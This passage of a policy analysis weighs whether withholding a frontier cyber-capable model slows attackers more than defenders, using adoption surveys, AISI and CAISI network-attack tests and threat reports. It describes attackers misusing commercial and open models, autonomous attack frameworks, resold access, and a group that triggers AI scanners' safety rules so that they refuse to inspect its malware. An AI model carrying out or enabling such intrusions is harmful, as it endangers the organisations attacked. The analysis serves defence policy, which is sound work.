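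Outages would be the easiest effect to count, since companies log failed requests. Attacks would be the hardest to count because the gap lasted only 19 days, break-ins often come to light months later, and a flaw introduced into code on 20 June could remain there for years before anyone exploits it. Researchers would also need customers' permission to see their requests to the model. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, only for safety purposes, and then deletes it in almost all cases, so most requests from before the suspension would have been gone by mid-July.

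## How quickly organisations adopt a new model

Most organisations that would have used a withheld model early already pay its supplier. Moving to a newer model can take them an afternoon, whereas a first purchase of an AI tool can take most of a year. Ignoring this difference leads to the argument that defenders lose little from a short delay, because companies buy software so slowly that very few would have moved to a model like Fable 5 within weeks.

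### Buying a tool and changing the model

| Step | First purchase | Newer model under an existing contract |
|---|---|---|
| Security review | Examine the supplier and who can see the company's code | Usually done already, unless the model gets new powers, such as running commands |
| Legal terms | Negotiate liability and ownership of the output | Usually unchanged |
| Data rules | Settle where the supplier stores code and for how long | Check again if storage or location differs |
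| Budget | Find new money, often in a yearly round | Approve a higher price, if there is one |
| Testing | Run a trial with a few teams | Repeat earlier tests on the new model |
| Rollout | Create accounts, train staff, write rules | Change a default setting, or let staff choose from a menu |

An embargo on one model doesn't stop anyone from buying the developer's other models. Suppose a hospital starts a nine-month purchase two months before a planned launch, and the launch then slips by six weeks. The hospital loses nothing, because the new model is already available when it signs the contract, seven months after the planned date. A software company that signed last year and would have switched on the first day loses the full six weeks. Slow purchasing protects the hospital only if its purchase wasn't waiting for the new model. If the hospital starts looking for a supplier when it reads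 about the launch, its whole timetable moves back by six weeks, as in the shifted curve calculated earlier.

Upgrades are slower when a company has built the model into a product it sells. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that answers 5.3 million questions a month. Verint first ruled out models that failed its checks on bias, privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability, which left eleven. It tested these on 451 questions and had three people grade a sample of the answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the most accurate answers but was available in only one of the four regions Verint needed outside the United States, so the company chose two other models. Verint has to take over a dozen products through this process, and its suppliers retire models roughly every 12 months.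 The paper doesn't report how long each step took.

Programmers who use a model as a tool can skip most of this, but data rules can stop them too. One day after Fable 5's release, Awesome Capital's *MSFT Curbs Internal Claude Fable Use on Data Retention* (2026), a finance blog post, reported in its headline that Microsoft had restricted its own staff's use of the model. Microsoft is a Glasswing partner with a large security staff, so even a well-equipped defender can be unable to adopt a model in its first week.

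US federal agencies can generally use a cloud service only after it has a security authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP, and getting one has often taken many months. An agency whose supplier already has one may get a new model much sooner than an agency whose supplier is still applying.

Buying through a familiar supplier also saves time. In a January 2026 survey of 100 large companies, 65% of respondents preferred products from their existing suppliers when such products were available, partly because purchasing was simpler. The investment firm a16z, which owns part of OpenAI, published the survey in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026).

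### What adoption surveys count

The best-known figures on AI adoption come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from the use of AI in "producing goods or services" to its use in "any of its business functions", so some of the apparent growth across that date would be due to the new wording.

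The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the national results, and an unofficial summary by Your AI Reference (2026) breaks them down by firm size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the same survey, weights firms by their number of employees. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, presents the business figures alongside a survey of individuals. VentureBeat reports data from Ramp, a payment-card company, which instead tracks which of its business customers pay for AI.

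| Who | What counts as adoption | When | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | AI in any business function | Dec 2025–May 2026 | 17–20% | U.S. Census Bureau |
| US firms, weighted by employees | The same | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Firms with at least 250 employees | The same | Dec 2025–May 2026 | 37% | Your AI Reference |
| Very large firms in information, finance and professional services | The same | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 50–60% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
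| Individuals | Generative AI used for work | Nov 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Ramp's business customers | Paying for AI | Apr 2026 | Just over 50% | VentureBeat |

The national figure is low mainly because most firms are small, and a hair salon and a maker of operating systems each count as one firm. Among firms with fewer than 20 workers, use barely changed between December and May. In the winter survey, firms as a whole expected use to reach 22% within six months. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, which charts data up to 9 August 2026, shows that use still rises with firm size, from about a fifth of the smallest firms to over a third of the largest.

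These percentages are a poor measure of how many firms use coding models, because a firm counts as an adopter even if only its sales staff use a chatbot. Sales is one of the most common uses, and more than half of adopters use AI in three or fewer business functions. The figures can also be too low, because a programmer may be using a new model through a personal account while the employer reports no AI use. This would help explain why the share is so much higher among individuals.

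None of the surveys covers whether firms use AI to find or repair vulnerabilities. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from a Washington think tank, finds that the strongest results for AI in cyber defence still come from pilots and controlled settings, with few deployments at scale. Security teams may therefore be well behind their companies' programmers in adopting AI.

### How fast existing customers switch

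In the a16z survey, 46% of OpenAI's large customers had GPT-5.2 in production. OpenAI released the model on 11 December 2025 and a16z published the results on 30 January, so these companies needed seven weeks at most. Of Anthropic's customers, 75% had Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5 in production, both released in the previous four months. These figures suggest that many large companies adopt a new model in less than a year. The figures may be somewhat high, because Wang and colleagues surveyed senior managers already involved in AI projects and did not choose them at random.

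Records of actual use show lower adoption, but some companies still start using a new model within weeks. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* draws on data from over a thousand companies that use its software to monitor their AI applications. In its first month, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in use at 17% of them. The share among Anthropic's own customers must have been higher, because the 17% is out of all the companies, including those that buy only from OpenAI or Google.

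Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied daily traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one interface. Use of each of three new models jumped on release and settled within a few weeks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared, its predecessor's traffic fell at once, while traffic to rival models hardly changed. OpenRouter's users can switch models by changing a name, and many of them are programmers, so they adopt new models at close to the fastest possible speed.

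Customers mostly upgrade to newer models from the same supplier. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 66% of people building AI products had done this, 11% had changed supplier, and 23% hadn't switched at all. An embargo on a supplier's new model would block this kind of upgrade. Its customers would have to go to a rival for a newer model, which few of those surveyed did when they had a choice.

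Organisations often start using a new model without moving most of their work to it. Companies monitored by Datadog kept old models running alongside new ones, and in March 2026, 22% of these companies still used GPT-4o, which came out in 2024. Fable 5 took on an especially small share of the work. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that it made up only 6% of the tokens (the units of text that suppliers charge for) that businesses bought from Anthropic in about its first month. By comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of the tokens bought from OpenAI.

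Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blames the price. Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as Sol. The same customers moved quickly when Anthropic offered a strong model for less. Opus 5 launched in late July, and within about a month businesses were spending more on it than on Fable 5, according to a press report, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users*. In July as a whole, the older Opus 4.8 still took the largest share of spending on Anthropic's models, 28%, according to figures from Ramp that Willison published.

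By early autumn, some companies had set cheaper models as the default for all staff. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the share of tokens going to frontier models, the most capable and expensive ones, at 45%, down from a peak of 53% in August. If programmers already write everyday code with a cheaper model, withholding the best one has little effect on their secure code generation. Token counts could understate the loss in code review, because a security team might use an expensive model only for the few files where a mistake would be most serious.

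### Why small changes still take months

Owners of software that calls a model directly may put off switching models, even though the change takes minutes. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) searched GitHub, where many programmers keep their code, for changes that replaced models that suppliers had switched off or were about to switch off. He found 5,139 candidates. Two people checked a sample of 300 and judged 62% genuine, so Kim adjusted his main estimates accordingly.

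About 82% of the genuine replacements came after the old model stopped working. The median change came 158 days after the supplier's announcement and 39 days after the shutdown. For a simple application, the median change added six lines of code. Popular projects switched no faster than obscure ones. Some of the delays did no harm, since fewer than half of the late changes were clearly repairs to something that had broken, and a few of the applications may have had no users.

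Longer notice helped a lot. Only 13% of the changes came late when OpenAI gave a year's notice before closing one of its services, compared with 89% when Anthropic gave between 60 and 114 days. A six-week embargo is shorter than any of these notices. If most owners ignore a two-month warning that their application will break, few will probably use a six-week delay to prepare for a model that will merely improve it. A security team that badly wants the new model has a stronger motive, but Kim's results suggest that a short delay pushes back the whole take-up curve and that preparation recovers little of the time.

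The study covers only people who replaced a retired model and mentioned it. It mostly leaves out those who moved to a newer model on its release day, long before the old one's retirement, so the 158 days describe slower adopters.

### Fast suppliers and slow customers

The organisations that adopt AI early differ from the rest in ways that matter for security. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) draws on OpenAI's records of its main business product up to March 2026. US public companies that had bought the product were larger and more valuable than those that hadn't, and spent more on research. Use also grew after purchase. Firms that had bought the product by June 2025 were producing about four times as much text with it nine months later.

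Spending is even less equal. In July 2026, the top 1% of Ramp's customers spent a median of about $8,000 per employee on AI, over 600 times the median firm's $11.95. Some of the big spenders are companies whose code runs on other people's machines.

An average adoption time doesn't show how unevenly a delay affects organisations. Suppose that ten of 1,000 organisations make the software in which 60% of everyone's exploitable flaws occur. Those ten would adopt a new model on its first day, while the other 990 would take a year. Withholding the model for 1.5 months delays each of the ten by that long. If rivals catch up after six months, the other 990 lose nothing, because they would not have started using the model by then.

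| How the average counts organisations | Share affected | Average loss in months |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation equally | 1% | 0.015 |
| By the share of flaws each could fix | 60% | 0.9 |

The second figure is 60 times the first, although both describe the same organisations and the same delay. The 60% is invented, but the direction of the error isn't in doubt as long as the fast adopters make software that the slow ones use.

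Like a browser maker, the company that hosts a hospital's appointment system can protect the hospital even if the hospital never buys a coding model, because one repair covers all of the company's customers. Fixing a firewall takes longer, because the manufacturer has to write a patch and the hospital has to install it. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a finding by the security company Mandiant that the four most commonly exploited vulnerabilities of 2024 were all in devices that, like firewalls, sit between an organisation's network and the internet. If an embargo delays the manufacturer's discovery of such a flaw by six weeks, the hospital gets the patch up to six weeks later, no matter how slowly the hospital itself buys software.

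Suppliers can't repair programs that an organisation wrote for itself. In *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite software that the US government develops for its own use, which commercial suppliers and open-source maintainers don't look after. They also note that hospitals and utilities run their systems all day, so installing every patch would disrupt their work. A tool that identifies the few urgent patches, or suggests another protection when patching is impossible, might help these organisations more than one that finds more flaws.

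Security companies have little commercial reason to build such tools. Ee and Kraprayoon call hospitals, utilities and port authorities "trailing-edge organizations" and say they are a small and fragmented group of customers. They cite one publicly funded exception, a programme of more than $40 million by the health research agency ARPA-H to build automatic repair tools for hospitals, with simulated hospital networks to test them on. Cost is another obstacle. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

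The R Street Institute, which opposes restricted access, describes a bank and an attacker with the same advanced model. The bank can run it on its own source code all day, while the attacker has to work from outside. This is an advantage for a large bank with its own programmers, and very large financial firms are among the heaviest users of AI. A small bank that rents all its software gains more from its suppliers' access than from its own.

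R Street also objects that restricted access favours large companies. The early partners in Project Glasswing were mostly large, but many of them make products that small firms depend on, so their access also protects those firms. The objection is strongest for a medium-sized company that writes a lot of its own software and is too little known to be chosen as a partner. No supplier will fix that company's code, and it might have adopted the model within weeks.

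### Open-source maintainers

Volunteers who maintain open-source software have no purchasing department, so they could in principle start using a new model within an hour of its release. But they may be slower in practice. All the applications in Kim's study were open-source projects, and most still took months to make a change of a few lines.

Searching a single small project for flaws costs fairly little. At $10 per million tokens and about ten tokens per line, Fable 5 could read a program of 100,000 lines once for $10. A thorough search that read the code 50 times would cost $500. A company could easily pay that, but a volunteer who earns nothing from the project might not, and would have to pay again for later versions. CSIS wants the US Congress to help open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities pay to find and fix flaws.

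Time is harder to supply, especially when a backlog of reports already fills a maintainer's hours. But anyone can search open-source code for flaws. A cloud company that depends on a volunteer's library can run the new model on it and send the volunteer a finished patch. Finding flaws then depends less on how soon the maintainer adopts the model than on how soon the library's richest users do, though somebody still has to approve the patch.

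### Take-up curves for the main groups

The table gives a plausible range for the share of each group using a new model at different times after its release. "Using" means doing some real work with the model, and the traffic measurements show that this can be far less than half of a user's work. The last column applies the earlier example, in which the delay is 1.5 months and rivals catch up after six months, and assumes steady growth between the dates shown.

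| Group | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | Basis | User-months lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large software makers, cloud firms and security vendors | 50–90% | 80–100% | 90–100% | 95–100% | Assumed | 1.3–1.5 |
| Other companies with an existing contract | 15–45% | 45–75% | 60–85% | 75–95% | Partly measured up to about 4 months, then assumed | 0.8–1.2 |
| Products with a model built in | 5–15% | 15–35% | 40–60% | 80–100% | Assumed, guided by Verint's yearly cycle and Kim's 158 days | 0.5–0.8 |
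| Small firms in general | 3–9% | 9–15% | 12–17% | 15–19% | Second row multiplied by the 20% that use any AI | 0.2 |
| Hospitals, utilities and small agencies | 0–2% | 0–5% | 5–15% | 15–40% | Assumed | 0.1–0.2 |
| Volunteer maintainers | 5–30% | 10–40% | 15–55% | 25–70% | Assumed | 0.2–0.8 |

The second row has the best evidence. Its lower figure for the first month comes from Datadog's 17%. Its upper figures come from the a16z survey, in which 46% of OpenAI's large customers had switched within seven weeks and 75% of Anthropic's within about four months. Companies in this row lose two to three times the 0.39 user-months used in earlier sections, because that figure came from a curve that starts at zero adoption and rises by only five points a month. For a very expensive model like Fable 5, the share of work affected would be much smaller.

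The row for hospitals, utilities and small agencies is the least certain, because no survey here separates them from other organisations or records when they changed models. They also lose less than the table shows if their purchases continue during the embargo. On these ranges, the argument from slow purchasing is about right for a hospital's own use of a coding model. But the hospital depends on companies in the first row to patch its browser, hosted systems and firewall, and those companies lose nearly the whole six weeks.

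## How easily attackers move between models

An embargo that sets those companies back nearly six weeks could still make software safer if it sets attackers back more. Threat reports give some idea of which models attackers use, and tests of those models show how well they can replace a stronger one.

### Which models attackers use

Most attackers probably use models that somebody else built. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast in 2025 that most threat groups would use or adapt commercial and open-source models, and Google's threat researchers found several groups doing so in 2026.

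A China-linked spy group used a program that let it choose between Claude, Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). The group used the models to write exploits and phishing messages and to fix errors in its code. ynet's *גוגל*, an Israeli news report, describes another China-linked group, UNC6508, that installs open-weight models on cloud computers it has broken into. The victim pays for the computing, and no AI company can see the group's prompts. APT42, a group linked to Iran, uses several models, including Gemini, to research targets, write phishing messages and develop tools.

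Some attackers run several models in one program. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) describes exploit_agent, which uses multiple models to examine software, develop attacks and carry them out without a human directing each step. In September, Google said it had not seen anyone use a fully automated attack on real targets. By 16 November it had found exploit_agent. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* links the program to activity against French websites.

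A group that can already choose between three suppliers loses very little time when one of them closes its account. But a withheld model may be more capable than any model those suppliers offer, and switching between them would not give the group that extra capability.

### What the models contributed

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to attack frameworks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These programs let a model run hacking tools, study the results and choose what to try next. Security testers originally built them for authorised exercises. Attackers combine them with cheap open models or with commercial models accessed through illegal resellers.

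The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The models made the attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. In one case Google's investigators handled, a criminal used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of login details in less than six hours. The chatbot's agents scanned for weak systems and fixed their own errors.

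The rise began in the month that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but the NCSC doesn't attribute it to Astra or any other leading model. The attackers were using cheap models to exploit weaknesses that organisations had left open, so they would have lost little if a developer had withheld its strongest model. An embargo can help only against attacks that cheap models can't carry out.

Google's November report describes AI agents that can already work backwards from a patch to write and test an exploit on their own. Withholding the next model might keep this from getting faster, but organisations need to install patches quickly either way.

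### What threat reports miss

Investigators can report only the misuse they detect, and some kinds are far easier to detect than others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers the misuse of Gemini and of other companies' tools, but Google can monitor requests only to its own tools, and nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on a private machine.

Suppose 100 groups use commercial models and another 100 run open-weight models privately. If investigators detect 40% of the commercial users and 5% of the open-weight users, their reports will cover 45 groups, 40 of which use commercial models. A reader would conclude that 89% of attackers depend on commercial models, when the true figure is 50%, and would therefore overestimate how much an embargo hurts attackers.

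The NCSC's evidence comes from incidents that organisations report, so it has a different bias. Attack frameworks are noisy on a network and therefore easy to spot, while a careful group that uses a model quietly may never appear in the figures. Some of the rise since September could also come from organisations learning to recognise the frameworks.

Investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used, even when they suspect AI. The UK prime minister said AI tools appeared to have enabled a November 2026 attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, but the government hasn't publicly identified those tools, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026). Even a report that names the model doesn't establish what the attacker would have done without it. Google has an interest in the threat looking serious because it sells security products, including one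 it introduced in response to its November findings.

Threat reports can therefore show that attackers use several models and switch between them, but not how many attackers would have used a withheld model or how much more damage they would have done with it.

### How far open-weight models are behind

Tests avoid this problem because researchers can give the same task to every model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures how far leading open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. AISI matched each open model with the closed model that had similar results and counted the months between their release dates. It estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

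The gap depends on the task. AISI tested models on 70 narrow tasks, each requiring one skill, such as exploiting a website or working out what a program does without its source code. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5 from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the main network test than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading cyber model. Seven months therefore looks like an underestimate of DeepSeek's lag on long attacks.

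The estimate also covers only the time open models took to reach the level of Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which preceded the jumps that AISI measured in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI warns that it can't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps as quickly. Peter Haigh, a deputy technology chief at the NCSC, nevertheless used a lag of 4 to 6 months to forecast that open models would have Astra's cyber abilities during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI's full range of 4 to 7 months holds, a model released in September 2026 would have an open equivalent between January and April 2027.

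A joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures more directly what attackers lose. CAISI (2026) reports results for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 and was the strongest open-weight model tested. The Decoder gives the leading US models' average score on ExploitBench. The last column of the table below shows Kimi K3's result divided by theirs.

| Test, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Share that Kimi K3 supplies |
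|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 32% | 76.2% | 42% |
| ExploitBench, flaws turned into full control (of 41) | 0 | 20 on average | 0% |
| Simulated company network, average steps completed (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 | 60% |
| Simulated company network, attempts that finished (of 10) | 1 | 6 or 7 for the best | 14–17% |

In the earlier example, attackers lost less than defenders only if the attackers' substitute supplied more than about 74% of the gain and defenders couldn't switch. Kimi K3 supplied less than that on every row. An attacker who had only open-weight models would have lost a great deal on hard attacks in mid-2026 by going without a leading model.

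However, test scores are an imperfect guide to damage, and the testers had switched off the US models' safeguards. Attackers using the public versions get only what the misuse classifiers let through. An embargo therefore takes much less from attackers if the model would otherwise be released with effective blocks than if it would be released without restrictions.

On simpler tasks, commercial substitutes came close to the best model. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview completed more than 85% of AISI's "apprentice" tasks, which suit someone with one to three years of security experience. GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and Codex 5.3 did about as well.

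An embargo might also slow the development of substitute models. The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers, may help explain why Kimi K3 trails on exploits. If open-weight developers do rely on distillation, they can't use it on a model that nobody outside its company can access. The effect would be smaller for cyber skills that public models already refuse to demonstrate.

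### Why a substitute can fail on a long attack

The company network in the table is from an AISI test called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the test's 32 steps. The model starts with access to the network and has to gain control of one system after another.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. By May, a newer version had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and AISI found that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10, so a second developer had matched Mythos Preview's April result within about a month. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of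 10 attempts. CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had finished The Last Ones before Kimi K3 did so once in July.

A small chance of failure at each step becomes a large one over the 32 steps of The Last Ones. If a model gets through each step with probability p, it finishes an attack of n steps with probability pⁿ. A model that finishes The Last Ones once in ten attempts has a p of about 93.1%, and one that finishes seven times in ten has a p of about 98.9%. The table applies these two values of p to attacks of different lengths.

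| Success at each step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93.1% | 81% | 49% | 10% |
| 98.9% | 97% | 89% | 70% |

The weaker model succeeds about 83% as often as the stronger one on a three-step attack, close to the 80% assumed earlier, but only a seventh as often on a 32-step attack.

Real steps aren't equally hard. If Kimi K3 had the same chance of success at every step, it should have completed about 12 steps on average, but it completed 17, so its failures probably cluster at a few difficult steps later on. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell whether models stall because they lack a particular skill or because they lose track of a long plan. A skilled attacker could help in either case by doing the hard step by hand or by giving the model one piece of the plan at a time.

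Repeated attempts also help. A model with a 10% success rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But the test has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, while each noisy attempt on a real company would give its security team another chance to notice.

An attacker who doesn't care which company it breaks into can spread its attempts over many targets. Suppose a gang attacks 1,000 networks as weak as The Last Ones, and the weaker model gets it into 100 of them and the stronger one into 700. If the gang has the staff to extort only 50 victims a month, either model gets it into more networks than it can use, so withholding the stronger one affects it little. But for spies who want the files of one particular company, the chance of success falls from 70% to 10%.

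### A network without a planted route

Real companies often have better defences than The Last Ones, which contains a path planted for the model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports a harder test, which simulates a research company with stronger security controls and no planted path. The model has to gain administrative control of the research systems.

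Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers were already using in July, never succeeded. A typical success cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. On this test, an attacker who had to replace either Astra model with Sol would have lost the ability to complete the attack alone.

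The perfect scores are weaker evidence about real break-ins than they appear. Nobody was monitoring the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Help Net Security quotes Haigh as cautioning that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also thought it "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of UK company networks on their own.

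AISI switched off OpenAI's safeguards for this test too. An attacker with an ordinary Astra account would first have to get past those safeguards, and might then need to get into the network and avoid its defenders. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who might get further with Sol than Sol did alone.

### What it costs to switch

When an AI company closes an attacker's account, the attacker needs another one. Google disabled the accounts and projects behind the misuse it found, but its November report describes underground services that resell unauthorised access to powerful models. The buyer can lose this access at any time if the real owner notices the bill or the AI company blocks the account.

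Google considers the price of premium models and powerful computers one of the main barriers for attackers. An embargo on an expensive model matters less to attackers who couldn't have afforded it. AISI found that open-weight models are much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices.

| Model | Cost of a full-length network attempt | Cost per narrow task, compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 (GLM-5.2) |
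| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 (Opus 4.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 (Opus 4.5) |

The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On these tasks, an attacker who switches to DeepSeek saves about 98% of the cost with no drop in success rate. On a long attack, an attacker can make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but that doesn't help if all 71 stall at the same step.

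These prices are for renting a model from its developer, who can still close an attacker's account. To avoid that risk, attackers have to run the model themselves. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 chips to run Kimi K3. UNC6508 avoids the expense by using its victims' computers, but it had to break in first, and a sudden rise in a cloud bill may alert the victim.

Attackers may also have to rewrite their instructions and tools, since a framework that works well with one model can work badly with another. This is probably less work for attackers than for a company like Verint, because an attacker can tolerate a model that fails most of the time, and several of the frameworks are freely available. Open-weight models save attackers some work too. When DeepSeek refused a task, AISI needed only a few repeated attempts, and Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting exploits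 or attacks.

### States, criminals and novices

Some attackers lose more than others when they have to switch models. The last column of this table is a judgement based on the tests and threat reports, because nobody has measured how much any attacker loses during an embargo.

| Attacker | Likely substitute | What switching costs | Likely loss in a six-week embargo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state with an equal model of its own | Its own model | Nothing | None |
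| Other state-backed spies | Several commercial models, or open-weight models on private or stolen computers | More skilled work on the hard steps | Large for a few well-defended targets, otherwise small |
| Organised criminals | Cheap open models and resold access | More failed attempts | Small while old weaknesses remain common |
| Novices | Public chatbots and ready-made frameworks | Skills they don't have | Large for complex attacks if safeguards would have failed, otherwise small |

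There may be no attackers in the first row. The security leaders who wrote to the US government in June thought China probably had private models beyond its public ones, but the threat reports show China-linked groups using Claude, Gemini and Codex. A group with a private model as good as these would have little reason to risk detection by an American company. Perhaps the state reserves its best private model for other teams, or has no private model at all.

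State-backed spies can replace a model with people more easily than other attackers can. A team that already knows how to move through a network may use a model mainly to save time, so when a weaker model stalls on a step, the team can complete it by hand. An embargo slows such a team and may also keep it from attacking many hard targets at once.

Criminals can choose easier victims. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient without changing their goals much, and a gang that wants money can get it from any company with an unpatched server. If most organisations fixed their old weaknesses, criminals would need new exploits or longer attacks. Substitute models are much worse at both, so an embargo would then hinder criminals more.

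Novices are the hardest attackers to judge. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes a large gain for attackers with few resources, but the NCSC found that the frameworks provided nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. Both can be true if the gain is mostly in scale. A novice who hands the whole attack to a model can't fix it if the model gets stuck at step 11, so having to use a weaker model sets a novice back more than an expert.

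But novices are also the least able to get past a misuse classifier. If the classifier stops them, they gain little from a public release, so an embargo adds little protection. An embargo protects against novices mainly when the model would otherwise be released without a classifier, or when someone is likely to find and share a simple way around the classifier.

### Advantages on each side

Attackers don't have the purchasing rules and legal reviews that slow companies down. A criminal can download an open-weight model in an evening, run it on a stolen account and drop it the next day if it doesn't work.

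Attackers can also exploit the safeguards in defenders' AI tools. According to ynet, a criminal group called TeamPCP found a way to make AI-based security scanners refuse to examine its malicious code by triggering their safety rules. A defender could send such files to a model with fewer restrictions, or treat a refusal as a warning, but only if somebody has planned for it.

A legitimate company, by contrast, can have a stable account, help from the supplier and, in some cases, verified access to abilities that the public version blocks. As New Zealand's NCSC suggests in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, it can also have the model check its private source code before release, which an attacker usually can't see.

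A withheld model's strengths affect what defenders and attackers each lose. The Decoder reports that the security company XBOW confirmed Mythos's strength in analysing source code. If a withheld model's main improvement is in reading source code, the owners of private software lose that improvement, while attackers who can't see the code lose much less. Both sides can read open-source code, so attackers lose there too. They also lose when the improvement is in moving through a network, as with Astra.

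Defenders don't yet have an equally strong use for that last skill. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* describes how models can help harden systems and detect threats, and a company can hire testers who use a model to attack its network and report the gaps. But Martin reports that David Chismon, a technology chief at the NCSC, said autonomous AI defence wasn't mature enough to rely on and that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. A model that can take over a network in 15 hours may find the gaps for a tester just as quickly, but the company's staff still have to close them.
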